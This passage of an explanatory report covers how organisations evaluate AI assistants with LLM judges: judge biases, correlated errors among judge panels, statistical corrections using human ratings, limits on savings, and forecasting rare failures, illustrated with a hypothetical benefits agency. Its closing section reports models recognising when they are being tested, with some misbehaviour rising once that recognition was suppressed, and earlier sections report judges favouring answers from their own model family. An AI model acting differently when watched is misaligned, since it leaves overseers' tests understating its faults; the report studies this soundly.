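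| | Passes everything | Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers flagged (of 1,000) | 0 | 900 |
| Good answers flagged (of 99,000) | 0 | 4,950 |
| Agreement with the truth | 99% | about 95% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.25 |

An agency that chose the judge with the higher agreement would pick the useless one. Kappa ranks the two correctly, but 0.25 looks poor for a judge that catches nine in ten failures. Miss rate and false alarm rate describe that judge better. Staff have to measure the miss rate on known failures, because a random sample of 200 answers would contain only about two failures.

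In output review, this judge produces 5,850 flags a day, of which 900 are real. Caseworkers would need about 290 hours a day to check them at three minutes each, and roughly 85% of the outputs they read would be fine. With so many false alarms, they would probably start to approve flagged outputs without checking them properly.

In system evaluation, the dashboard would show a failure rate of 5.85% when the true rate is 1%. If the true rate doubled, the dashboard figure would rise only to 6.7%, because false alarms make up most of it. Managers could easily mistake 1,000 additional wrong answers a day for ordinary variation. Staff can use a sample of human labels to correct such figures, but only if they know a correction is needed.

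### Order, length and authorship

The calculation treats the judge's mistakes as random. Many are systematic, so they can favour one kind of answer in every comparison.

*Position bias* is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer the same questions twice, then asked three models to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%, and most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured the answer shown first. The test was unusually hard because the answers were so alike that even people might have struggled to choose between them. The common remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times.

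Order can also matter when a judge is not comparing two answers. In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) had four models small enough to run on a laptop check 49 prompt and response pairs against regulatory checklists. Changing the order of the checklist questions lowered a judge's agreement with the correct labels by up to 25 percentage points. The exact size of the effect is uncertain with only 49 cases, but a regulator reading the compliance score would not expect it to depend on question order.

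*Length bias* is a judge's tendency to prefer longer answers even when they are no better. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing numbered lists and added a reworded copy of each list, which made the answers longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. All three judges are long out of date, so the rates are weak evidence about current models, but an organisation can repeat the test on its own judge in an afternoon.

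In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found mixed evidence that language models favour their own answers when acting as judges. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. They had too little data to establish whether the models were biased. Dussert cites a later experiment by Xu and colleagues, which used 2,245 profiles from 24 occupations. Models assessing job applications favoured those written by a model from their own family, regardless of quality, and the measured bias ranged from 67% to 82% depending on the model.

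### What the judge is not shown

A judge can also miss an error because it lacks the source material the answer should be based on. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to answer. A judge that received only this reply found no fault with it in three separate runs. When the judge also received the passages, it flagged the reply because one passage contained a price range.

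Three researchers at the company Hosho tested language models as judges on seven public datasets, changing only what the judge saw. On one dataset, a collection of factual claims, they measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad items flagged and the share of good items left alone, with 0.5 being chance. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source text and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but using it did not make up for the missing source text.

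When given only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judges still found 98% of the errors they found with the full text. A plausible but unrelated document of the same length raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. When judges assessed news summaries, seeing the original article improved their precision (the share of complaints that point to a real error), but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that improvement. Many different summaries of an article are acceptable, so a judge may treat harmless differences from the reference as mistakes.

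Reference answers help with questions that have only one right answer. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 marked wrong answers to mathematics problems as correct in 14 of 20 trials. When it first solved the problem separately and used that solution as a reference, the number fell to 3. For the benefits agency, a reference figure for the income limit would be useful, but a sample letter for every situation might not be.

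The consequences are worse when software acts on a judge's reports automatically. Some systems return the judge's criticisms to the model, which revises its answer without anyone checking whether the criticisms are right. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak tested this on instructions with constraints that a program could check, and compared how many constraints the answers met afterwards:

| What the model received | Constraints met |
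|---|---|
| Nothing (original answer) | 84% |
| Reports from a judge that had not seen the task | 70% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% |
| A correct list of the constraints it had failed | 90% |

Each further round of uninformed feedback lowered the result again. This condition is harsher than normal use, since few real judges are given no information about the task. But in an exploratory test, the damage was nearly as great when the judge was given the user's request without the constraints, as can happen when an operator puts its rules in a separate instruction. Answers to factual questions also got worse when the judge had the question but not the source. In arithmetic, the loss was too small to distinguish from chance.

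In the benefits agency, a judge without the current rules could reject a right answer and insist on last year's income limit. The automatic revision would then add a mistake to the answer the claimant receives. Before running their experiments, the three authors committed to detailed predictions from a theory of regulation, and only 32 of the 81 they tested passed. Their measurements therefore deserve more confidence than the theory.

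### Errors that judges share

Even with the right material, a judge will miss the assistant's mistake if it misreads the material in the same way. An organisation may try to avoid this by choosing a judge from another developer, but models from different developers can still make the same mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' mistakes overlap. Like kappa, their measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance given each model's accuracy. It also distinguishes models that choose the same wrong answer from models that choose different wrong ones. They then had nine judge models mark other models' free-text answers right or wrong, and compared the marks with those models' results on multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

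Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama got 51% of the multiple-choice versions right, against 41% for the smaller Qwen. The correlation between similarity and marks extended beyond related models, and it held for every judge even after the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy. To prove that similarity causes the higher marks, they note, researchers would need to make models less similar without making them less capable.

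They also compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern, with more overlap among models that shared a developer or underlying design. So although better models make fewer mistakes, another good model has a harder time catching the ones that remain.

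In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges on 400 pairs of answers for which the better answer was known. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors correlate at that level, then whenever one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent.

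Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the answer key. Suppose three judges each err independently in 4% of cases, and the key is wrong in another 4%. When the key is wrong, all three will usually be marked wrong, and their measured errors will correlate at about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that changing up to 10% of the labels at random barely affected the correlation among ten weaker judges. This finding is less reassuring for judges that are wrong only 8% of the time, because a few bad labels would make up a much larger share of their errors.

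*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with another kind of automated judge and found that the LLM judges repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident errors. Shared training could explain this, but so could conventions that the human raters followed and never wrote down.

### Do more judges help?

A panel of judges is a natural response to the faults of a single one. If the members' mistakes were independent, a majority vote would cancel most of them. When the mistakes overlap, a standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent votes the panel is worth:

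effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ)

A panel of *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ is worth *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.6.

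The panel was right 72.0% of the time on this task, and its best member 71.8%. On two related tasks, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Kohli treated the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many sentences that people disagree about, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

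Sending a person only the cases on which judges disagree can miss errors that all the judges share. In Kohli's test, all nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items and were wrong on about 29 of them, so a reviewer who saw only split votes would have seen none of those 29. Dussert proposes treating disagreement among judges as a sign of uncertainty and sending those cases to a person. This is still a reasonable way to choose cases for a reviewer who has little time, if the reviewer also sees some unanimous verdicts.

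Suppose the benefits agency sends an answer to a caseworker only if two judges flag it, and each judge again catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good answers. If the judges' mistakes were independent, caseworkers would receive about 1,060 flagged answers a day, of which 810 would be actual failures. If their false alarms and their misses each correlated at 0.56, caseworkers would receive about 3,740, of which 860 would be actual failures. Adding the second judge would still reduce the workload, but by much less than if their mistakes were independent.

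Shared mistakes can also make a comparison between two systems look more certain than it is. If ten judges vote on 100 pairs of answers, an analyst may treat the votes as 1,000 independent pieces of evidence, even though the judges tend to make mistakes on the same pairs. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 pairs rated by ten open-weight judges (five models that anyone can download, each with two styles of prompt). In up to 28% of these sets, counting every vote separately produced a statistically significant difference, but counting each pair once did not.

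Panels do better when their members make different errors. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models correlated with each other at about 0.4, whether or not the models came from the same company, but at only 0.07 with the errors of smaller open-weight models. Adding five small models to six leading ones roughly doubled the number of effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. This mixed panel was also the most accurate on a set of safety comparisons, at 71%. On the general comparisons, though, three leading models reached 93.3% and the mixed panel 91.5%, because weaker judges make more errors, even though their errors are more independent.

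Earlier evidence was more favourable to panels. Kohli cites a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues in which panels of smaller, varied models outperformed single large judges on six datasets. Dussert reports that these panels cost a seventh as much. Kohli argues that the earlier and later findings are compatible, because a panel can improve on its average member without beating its best one. An organisation that does not know which judge is best for its task may therefore gain from a panel.

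### Compared with the people they replace

Human raters are also imperfect. Arnal and colleagues needed more than 4,000 hours of expert time to grade the answers to their 413 questions, and pairs of experts still often disagreed. Few organisations could repeat that for every new version of a model. Those that hire cheaper raters may get less reliable ratings than an LLM judge would give. In the empathy study, Kumar and colleagues found LLMs more reliable than crowdworkers under all four rating schemes.

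Model judges also don't tire as human reviewers do, and their consistency makes their faults easier to study. Staff can swap the order of two answers, pad one of them or remove a source, then run the same judge again and see what changes. Human reviewers are harder to test this way because they remember answers they have already graded.

Because a model judge is consistent, its errors do not cancel out. Scores from ten human raters with different habits may average out to a fair one, but a single model that overrates long answers will keep doing so however many it scores. This matters less when managers only want to know whether a system has improved, since a constant bias affects the old and new versions equally. But if the new version writes longer answers, the judge may score it much higher even if it is no better.

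For some requirements, ordinary code avoids these problems. A program can check that an answer cites an existing form or that the income limit it states matches the current figure in the agency's database. It applies the same test to every conversation, and its mistakes are unlikely to be the same as the assistant's. In the revision experiment, such a program produced the correct list of failed constraints that led to the best result.

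Small models that only test whether one statement follows from another are a middle option between ordinary code and an LLM judge. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak found that a checker built on such a model caught 92.7% of errors in answers based on source documents, while an LLM judge with the same documents caught 91.5%. The checker also raised a quarter fewer false alarms. However, it performed close to chance on summaries, where good writing rephrases the source. The agency could therefore leave figures and form numbers to code and use an LLM judge for questions that code cannot settle, such as whether the assistant answered the question the claimant asked. People disagree more often about these questions, so the agency will also find it harder to tell whether the judge is right.

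## How many human judgements does an automated evaluation still need?

In system evaluation, organisations often use human ratings only to check the LLM judge. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, describes how they discard the experts' ratings once the judge has passed and rely on its scores alone. The sample of rated answers is often chosen for convenience, and few organisations justify its size. Kim thinks this may be adequate for low-stakes benchmarks, but not for work such as auditing the safety of mental health tools, where an undetected error can hurt someone.

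In the benefits agency, the scores from the judge that caught nine in ten bad answers gave a failure rate of 5.85% when the true rate was 1%. Kim proposes to keep the human ratings and use them to correct such figures, a design statisticians call *two-stage sampling*. The judge first scores every answer. People then rate a random subset, and the differences between their ratings and the judge's scores are used to correct the overall average.

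### Correcting the judge's average

The correction uses these quantities:

- *N* is the number of answers in the evaluation, and *i* stands for any one of them.
- *Y*ᵢ is the rating a person gives answer *i*, or would give if asked.
- *m*ᵢ is a prediction of that rating, based on the judge's score.
- πᵢ is the probability that staff select answer *i* for human rating.
- δᵢ is 1 if they do select it and 0 if they don't.
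- θ̂ is the estimate of the average rating people would give if they rated all *N* answers.

For an average, Kim's estimator works out as:

θ̂ = (1/*N*) × Σ [ *m*ᵢ + (δᵢ/πᵢ) × (*Y*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ) ]

The sum includes the predicted rating of every answer. For each answer that a person also rated, it adds the human rating minus the prediction, multiplied by 1/πᵢ, where πᵢ is the probability that the answer was chosen for human rating. If staff rate one answer in 50 at random, each difference is multiplied by 50, because it represents the rated answer and 49 others that nobody rated.

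Statisticians call this estimator *doubly robust* because it remains valid if either the predictions or the selection probabilities are right. Here the staff know the selection probabilities exactly because they set them. Over many random draws, δᵢ/πᵢ averages 1, so the two *m*ᵢ terms cancel and only the human ratings remain. A poor judge therefore makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

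Suppose caseworkers at the agency rate 1,000 random answers out of the day's 100,000. On average, they will find about 50 good answers that the judge flagged and one bad answer that it missed. The judge's figure of 5.85% is therefore too high by about 49 in 1,000, or 4.9 percentage points, and subtracting this gives roughly the true rate of 1%.

This simple version treats every flagged answer as a certain failure, even though 85% of flags are false alarms. Its margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points either way, compared with 0.6 for the caseworkers' 1,000 ratings alone, so the agency would do better to ignore the judge than to correct it like this. If the agency instead assigns a 15% chance of failure to flagged answers and 0.1% to the rest, the judge helps, but the margin is barely smaller than 0.6 points.

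### The number of ratings

The number of human ratings needed depends on how well the judge's scores predict them. Kim measures this with *R*², the squared correlation between the human ratings and the predictions made from the judge's scores. It is 0 if the scores carry no information about the human ratings and 1 if the scores determine the ratings completely.

Suppose that *n*\* human ratings would be precise enough without a judge. Let σ² be the variance of the human ratings, which measures how widely they spread, and let π be the share of answers that people rate. The two-stage design is equally precise when:

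σ²/*n*\* ≈ (1/*N*) × [ σ² + ((1 − π)/π) × σ² × (1 − *R*²) ]

The left side is the variance of an average of *n*\* human ratings. The first term on the right is the variance if people rated all *N* answers, and the second is the penalty for using predictions in place of most of those ratings. Solving for the number of human ratings, *n* = π*N*, gives:

*n* = *N* / [ 1 + (*N*/*n*\* − 1)/(1 − *R*²) ]

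In Kim's example, 200 human ratings would have been enough on their own and *R*² is 0.7. If the judge scores 2,000 answers, the formula gives 2,000 / (1 + 9/0.3), or about 65 human ratings. Judging more answers soon stops helping:

| Answers the judge scores | Human ratings needed |
|---|---|
| 200 | 200 |
| 400 | 92 |
| 1,000 | 70 |
| 2,000 | 65 |
| 10,000 | 61 |
| Unlimited | 60 |

The minimum number of human ratings is *n*\* × (1 − *R*²), which here is 200 × 0.3 = 60. More judge scores make the estimate of the average prediction more precise, but measuring how far the predictions are from what people think requires human ratings.

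The agency's judge saves much less work. To estimate a 1% failure rate to within half a percentage point with 95% confidence, caseworkers working alone would have to rate about 1,520 answers. Because most of the judge's flags are false alarms, its *R*² is only 0.13, and caseworkers using it would still have to rate about 1,330. At three minutes per answer, the judge saves them about ten hours out of 76.

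Staff have to estimate *R*² from a pilot study before they can use the formula. If the pilot suggests 0.7 but the true value is 0.5, the 65 ratings in Kim's example will be only as precise as about 126 human ratings, instead of the planned 200. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value of *R*², or checking how the answer changes over a plausible range.

Disagreement among the human raters also limits *R*², since no automated judge can predict one expert's random variation. In the EuroExec study of business questions, two experts' scores correlated at only 0.29. If the disagreement is random variation around a shared view, even a judge that predicted that view perfectly would have an *R*² of 0.29. Such a judge could reduce the number of expert ratings needed from 200 to 142 at best.

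### Why a judge rarely saves more than half

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved a limit on these savings in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. Their theorem covers evaluations in which every answer passes or fails, and the judge also gives a pass or a fail. People rate a uniformly random sample, and the judge alone scores a larger one. The estimator must be unbiased, meaning right on average, and may not use a model of which questions are hard.

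Under these assumptions, the judge can make *n* human ratings as informative as at most *n* / (1 − ρ²) ratings, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. This is the same limit as Kim's floor, with ρ² in place of *R*². Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the judged model succeeds. In that case, using the judge helps no more than doubling the number of human ratings would.

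The agency's assistant fails on 1,000 of 100,000 answers, so a judge no more reliable than the assistant makes at least 1,000 mistakes. In the best case, it catches every real failure and its only mistakes are 1,000 false alarms. Half of its flags are then wrong, ρ² is just under 0.5, and people still have to do about half the rating.

The limit Dorner and colleagues describe applies when the judge's error rate is no lower than that of the model it evaluates. They had in mind newly released leading models, which may be better than any available judge, but the condition also covers a modest assistant with an easy job. If an assistant succeeds 99% of the time, the limit applies unless the judge is right more than 99% of the time. The agency's judge is right about 95% of the time, so the limit would apply to such an assistant.

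Kim's example, which reduces 200 ratings to 65, is consistent with the limit even though it seems to break it. Kim assumes an *R*² of 0.7, while Dorner and colleagues show when a judge can reach such a value. They also prove that if a judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, this kind of correction can multiply the value of human ratings by at most 2/ε. For pass-or-fail ratings, an *R*² of 0.7 therefore requires a judge that makes at most 60% as many mistakes as the model it judges. With an *R*² of 0.5, Kim's example would need at least 100 ratings.

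In practice, savings are often well below the limit. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible saving on MT-Bench and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the saving exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged LLaMA-2-7B, a much weaker model. Letting the judge report a probability instead increased the saving somewhat, but it stayed below a factor of two when the judged model was the stronger of the pair. These models are old, but the theorem applies to any pair that meets its conditions.

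An organisation can avoid the limit when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A judge given the current benefits rules might make far fewer mistakes than an assistant that has to find the right rule during a conversation. Judges can also save more human judgements when the organisation has chosen a weaker model to keep costs down.

The theorem covers only unbiased estimators, so another option is to accept some bias. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate a model's failure rate together with the judge's error rates, and use human ratings to confine those error rates to a plausible range. Narrowing the range makes the estimate steadier, but introduces bias if the range excludes the true error rates. In their tests, this method reduced the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true value) by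 up to about 9% compared with other methods that treated all answers alike. A version that grouped answers by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when human ratings were scarce, but even those gains would not remove the need for human ratings.

### Choosing which answers people rate

An organisation can also make each human rating more informative by choosing where to use it. In *stratified sampling*, staff divide the answers into groups, called strata, and draw a random sample from each. Kim gives an example with two groups of 500 answers. The judge predicts human ratings well in one group (*R*² = 0.8) and poorly in the other (*R*² = 0.3). Each of these designs is at least as precise as 200 human ratings without a judge:

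| Design | Rated where the judge predicts well | Rated where it predicts poorly | Total ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 33 | 61 | 94 |
| Same rate in both groups | about 51 | about 51 | about 101 |
| Poor allocation | 150 | 45 | 195 |

The poor design collects most of its ratings where the judge already predicts what people will say. It is much worse than ignoring the groups, which by Kim's formula needs only seven more ratings than the best design. Across the cases Kim examined, stratifying saved at most 12.9% compared with a single sampling rate, and little more than 2% when the judge's quality differed less between groups. Calculating the allocation may be useful mainly for avoiding a bad one.

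Staff can also group answers by the judge's own scores. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on three datasets of human preferences and on 19 systems that answer questions with citations. They sorted answers into ten bins by score, had people rate the same share of each bin, and averaged the human ratings with each bin weighted by its size. Staff use the judge's scores only to draw the sample, so they don't have to fit a correction. Sorting captured most of the benefit available from the scores. In the main tests, in which people rated a quarter of the answers, the best correction of the kind they studied reduced the mean squared error by only a further 1% to 5%.

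Rating a larger share of the answers in some bins than in others can save more ratings, and the saving can exceed the theorem's factor of two because the theorem assumes uniform sampling. The agency could have caseworkers rate about 170 flagged answers and 240 unflagged ones, then weight each group's results by its share of all answers. In theory, these 410 ratings would give an estimate as precise as one from 1,520 randomly chosen answers.

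But in about three samples out of four, the 240 unflagged answers would contain no failures, and the agency might conclude that its judge misses nothing. If the judge missed many more failures than the agency assumed when planning the sample, the estimate would be much less precise than expected. Liu and colleagues found the same weakness in real data, where unequal sampling sometimes increased the error because the judge was confident about answers on which human ratings varied widely.

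Using an early batch of human ratings to plan the rest also had mixed results. A cautious version of this approach beat the version based on scores alone for 17 of the 19 question-answering systems, but in only one of eight tests on the preference data. When Liu and colleagues pooled the early and later ratings for the question-answering systems, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 88% to 94% of the time.

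Organisations that want to choose which answers people rate as they go, or stop once the result is precise enough, need a method designed for this. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) proposes one whose intervals remain valid whenever the organisation stops. An agency without a statistician would be safer taking equal shares from each bin and fixing the number of ratings in advance.

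### When a calibration expires

The designs so far use fresh human ratings in every evaluation. It is cheaper to measure the judge's miss rate and false alarm rate once and use them to correct later results. The formula for this, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, comes from medical testing:

true failure rate = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)

The agency's judge has a false alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 10%, and it flags 5.85% of answers. The formula subtracts the false alarm rate from the share flagged, then divides by one minus the sum of the two error rates. This gives 0.85% / 0.85, or 1%, which is correct.

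Suppose a new version of the assistant fails 1.5% of the time but writes more clearly, so the judge's false alarm rate falls to 4.5%. The judge flags 5.78% of its answers, and the formula, still using the judge's old error rates, gives a failure rate of 0.92%. Managers would see a slight improvement even though the new version makes serious mistakes 50% more often.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that a judge's error rates can change greatly depending on which model it grades. He measured judges by the formula's denominator, Youden's *J*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.38 when it graded answers from Qwen 2.5, but only 0.09 when it graded answers from Gemma 3. On mathematics questions, the gap was smaller (0.52 against 0.40) and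 could have been due to chance.

The formula divides by *J*, so a low *J* magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. In the biology test, using one set of error rates for both models produced a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate. In Fiedler's simulations, the corrected comparison was sometimes further from the truth than the judge's raw scores.

He therefore recommends measuring *J* separately for each model and reporting the difference, which requires more human judgements than reusing one estimate. A difference close to zero supports using the same error rates but does not prove that doing so is safe. Once an organisation has established that a judge treats a set of models alike, it can reuse the error rates for those models in later evaluations.

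When only the judge changes, staff can run the new judge on answers that people have already rated and calculate new error rates without further human ratings. People have to rate some new answers when the assistant changes or when its users change, for instance if a new benefit brings in thousands of questions of a kind the judge has never graded. The 65 ratings in Kim's example therefore cover only one evaluation, and an agency that updates its assistant every month should expect to need that many new ratings every month.

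### What an accurate average leaves out

All these methods assume the human ratings are correct. If caseworkers recognise only 80% of bad answers, the agency's estimate will settle at 0.8% instead of 1%, and more ratings will only make the wrong figure look more certain. If the caseworkers are using last year's income limit and the judge has the new one, the correction will replace the judge's right verdicts with their mistakes. Kim acknowledges that treating human judgement as the gold standard is a pragmatic choice in many clinical settings, where experts' ratings may be unreliable.

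Raters sometimes disagree because people can reasonably differ about the same item, not because one of them has made an error. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) therefore treats the spread of human opinions as something to measure in its own right. An average hides that spread. For example, if half the caseworkers find an answer clear and half find it confusing, a score in the middle reflects neither group's opinion.

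An average can also hide a serious problem in a small group. Suppose self-employed claimants account for 1% of the agency's conversations and the assistant gives a fifth of them a wrong answer. This adds only 0.2 percentage points to the overall failure rate, well within the agency's chosen margin of half a point. Staff can check for such a problem by making these claimants a separate group and rating more of their conversations, but only if they already suspect it.

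The estimate also applies only to the conversations from which staff drew the sample, not to questions that claimants have not yet asked. Even within those conversations, a random sample is a poor way to find rare failures. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a particular dangerous mistake, about ten claimants a day will receive it. A random sample of 1,330 conversations is large enough to measure the agency's average failure rate, but it has only a 12% chance of including a conversation with that mistake.

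## What happens when a deployed model is asked something nobody tested?

Before the benefits agency releases a new version of its assistant, it has no real conversations with it to sample, so it has to rely on test questions to evaluate the new version. Claimants will soon ask questions unlike any of those in the test.

Doshi-Velez and Glassman, in *Contextual Evaluation of AI*, explain why a longer list of questions does not solve the problem. Developers of a narrow system, such as one that reads handwritten digits, can describe the images it will receive, test it on digits from a new country and flag images that don't fit. Nobody can similarly describe every document people will ask a language model to summarise. The right answer also depends on the user. One clinician may want a summary of a patient's history to find chronic conditions, while another may want one to check whether a new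 treatment is safe for the same patient.

Doshi-Velez and Glassman conclude that tests before release can flag problems with a model, but that good results are not enough to trust it. This is a little too strong for an assistant with a limited job, since good answers to 1,000 questions about housing support are some evidence that it will answer the next one well. How strong that evidence is depends on what the tests left out.

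A benefits agency's automated tests of its assistant can leave out rare versions of questions the agency did test, such as one about housing support from a claimant with two jobs in two countries. They can also miss whole kinds of question, such as those about a benefit introduced last month, or a quality of the answers, such as whether they discourage people from appealing. Adding more questions helps find rare failures, and adding more varied ones helps cover the missing kinds, but neither will show whether the assistant discourages appeals unless its answers are scored for that.

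### What 3,000 tests without a failure can show

Suppose the assistant answers 3,000 test questions, drawn at random from the kinds the agency knows about, and fails none of them. If its true failure rate is *p* and the failures are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* questions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time satisfies:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

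Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. With 3,000 questions, the agency can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 0.1%. At 100,000 conversations a day, that still allows 100 failures a day. To bring the limit down to one a day, the agency would need 300,000 test questions without a failure, as many as it gets in three days.

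The rule assumes that whoever grades the answers notices every failure. If the grader is a judge that misses 10% of failures, the limit rises slightly, to 111 failures a day. If graders notice failures as rarely as Anthropic's testers noticed dangerous commands, the limit rises to more than 700.

Suppose that 2% of the agency's traffic, or 2,000 conversations a day, concerns the new benefit, which the tests do not cover. The limit of 0.1% applies to the other 98,000 conversations, but the assistant could be wrong in any number of the 2,000. If it gets a fifth of them wrong, 400 claimants a day receive bad advice, four times the agency's supposed maximum. Testing another 3,000 questions of the old kinds would halve the limit for the 98,000 conversations but still set no limit for the 2,000.

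If staff had instead drawn their 3,000 questions at random from current traffic, about 60 would have concerned the new benefit. If the model had failed on none of those 60, staff could have put an upper bound of 5% on the failure rate for that benefit, or 100 conversations a day. Random sampling covers each kind of question roughly in proportion to how often claimants ask it, so it can't cover questions they haven't started asking.

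### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A language model's answers vary, so a question it answers safely once may still produce a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this variation to predict failures that a small test would miss. They call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its *elicitation probability*, and forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of queries than the one tested.

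The researchers first estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each test query, either by sampling many answers or by reading the probability the model assigns to one particular harmful answer. They convert each *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Then they fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed each one. Extending the line to a share of one in 100,000 gives a forecast for the worst query in 100,000.

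The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, which gives a straight line on this scale. In an invented example for the benefits assistant, the agency measures the top two rows below and forecasts the others:

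| Number of questions | Chance that the worst one produces a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |

As powers of ten, these chances have exponents of −6, −4, −2.7 and −1.8, so each tenfold increase in questions multiplies the exponent by two thirds. An agency that asked each of its 1,000 test questions once would almost certainly see no failure, yet the trend would imply that a single day's traffic includes a far riskier question.

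Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, it was that close 72% of the time. Forecasting too low is the dangerous error, and the method did so 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the ten worst.

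The forecasts in these tests were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the same forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average, a factor of about 3,000. The method is therefore better suited to warning that failures may appear after a clean test than to predicting a particular failure rate.

The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the two distributions differ, though they acknowledge that attackers adapt and that users find new uses for a model. Somebody must define the harmful behaviour before anyone can estimate its probability. An agency that tests questions about housing support can use the method to forecast failures on rarer questions about housing support, but not on a benefit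 it never tested.

### When the model recognises a test

A model may behave differently in tests than in use, even when the questions look alike to people. One possible cause is *evaluation awareness*, the model's recognition that it is being tested.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and agent sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about every record, such as whether the request seemed to serve a genuine need, and used the share of "test" answers as the record's score. They then calculated AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

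The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best. Li and colleagues treat the figures as an upper bound, because a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. That holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. Part of the score reflects writing style. In a separate comparison of six models, all six rated conversations written by Claude as more like real use, and the identity of the writer explained 11% of the variation in scores.

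A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic checked for this in Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing the model's internal representations of being in an evaluation. Some forms of misbehaviour became modestly more common, according to a passage quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Claude Opus 4.6*. Ordinary tests therefore somewhat understated that model's misbehaviour.

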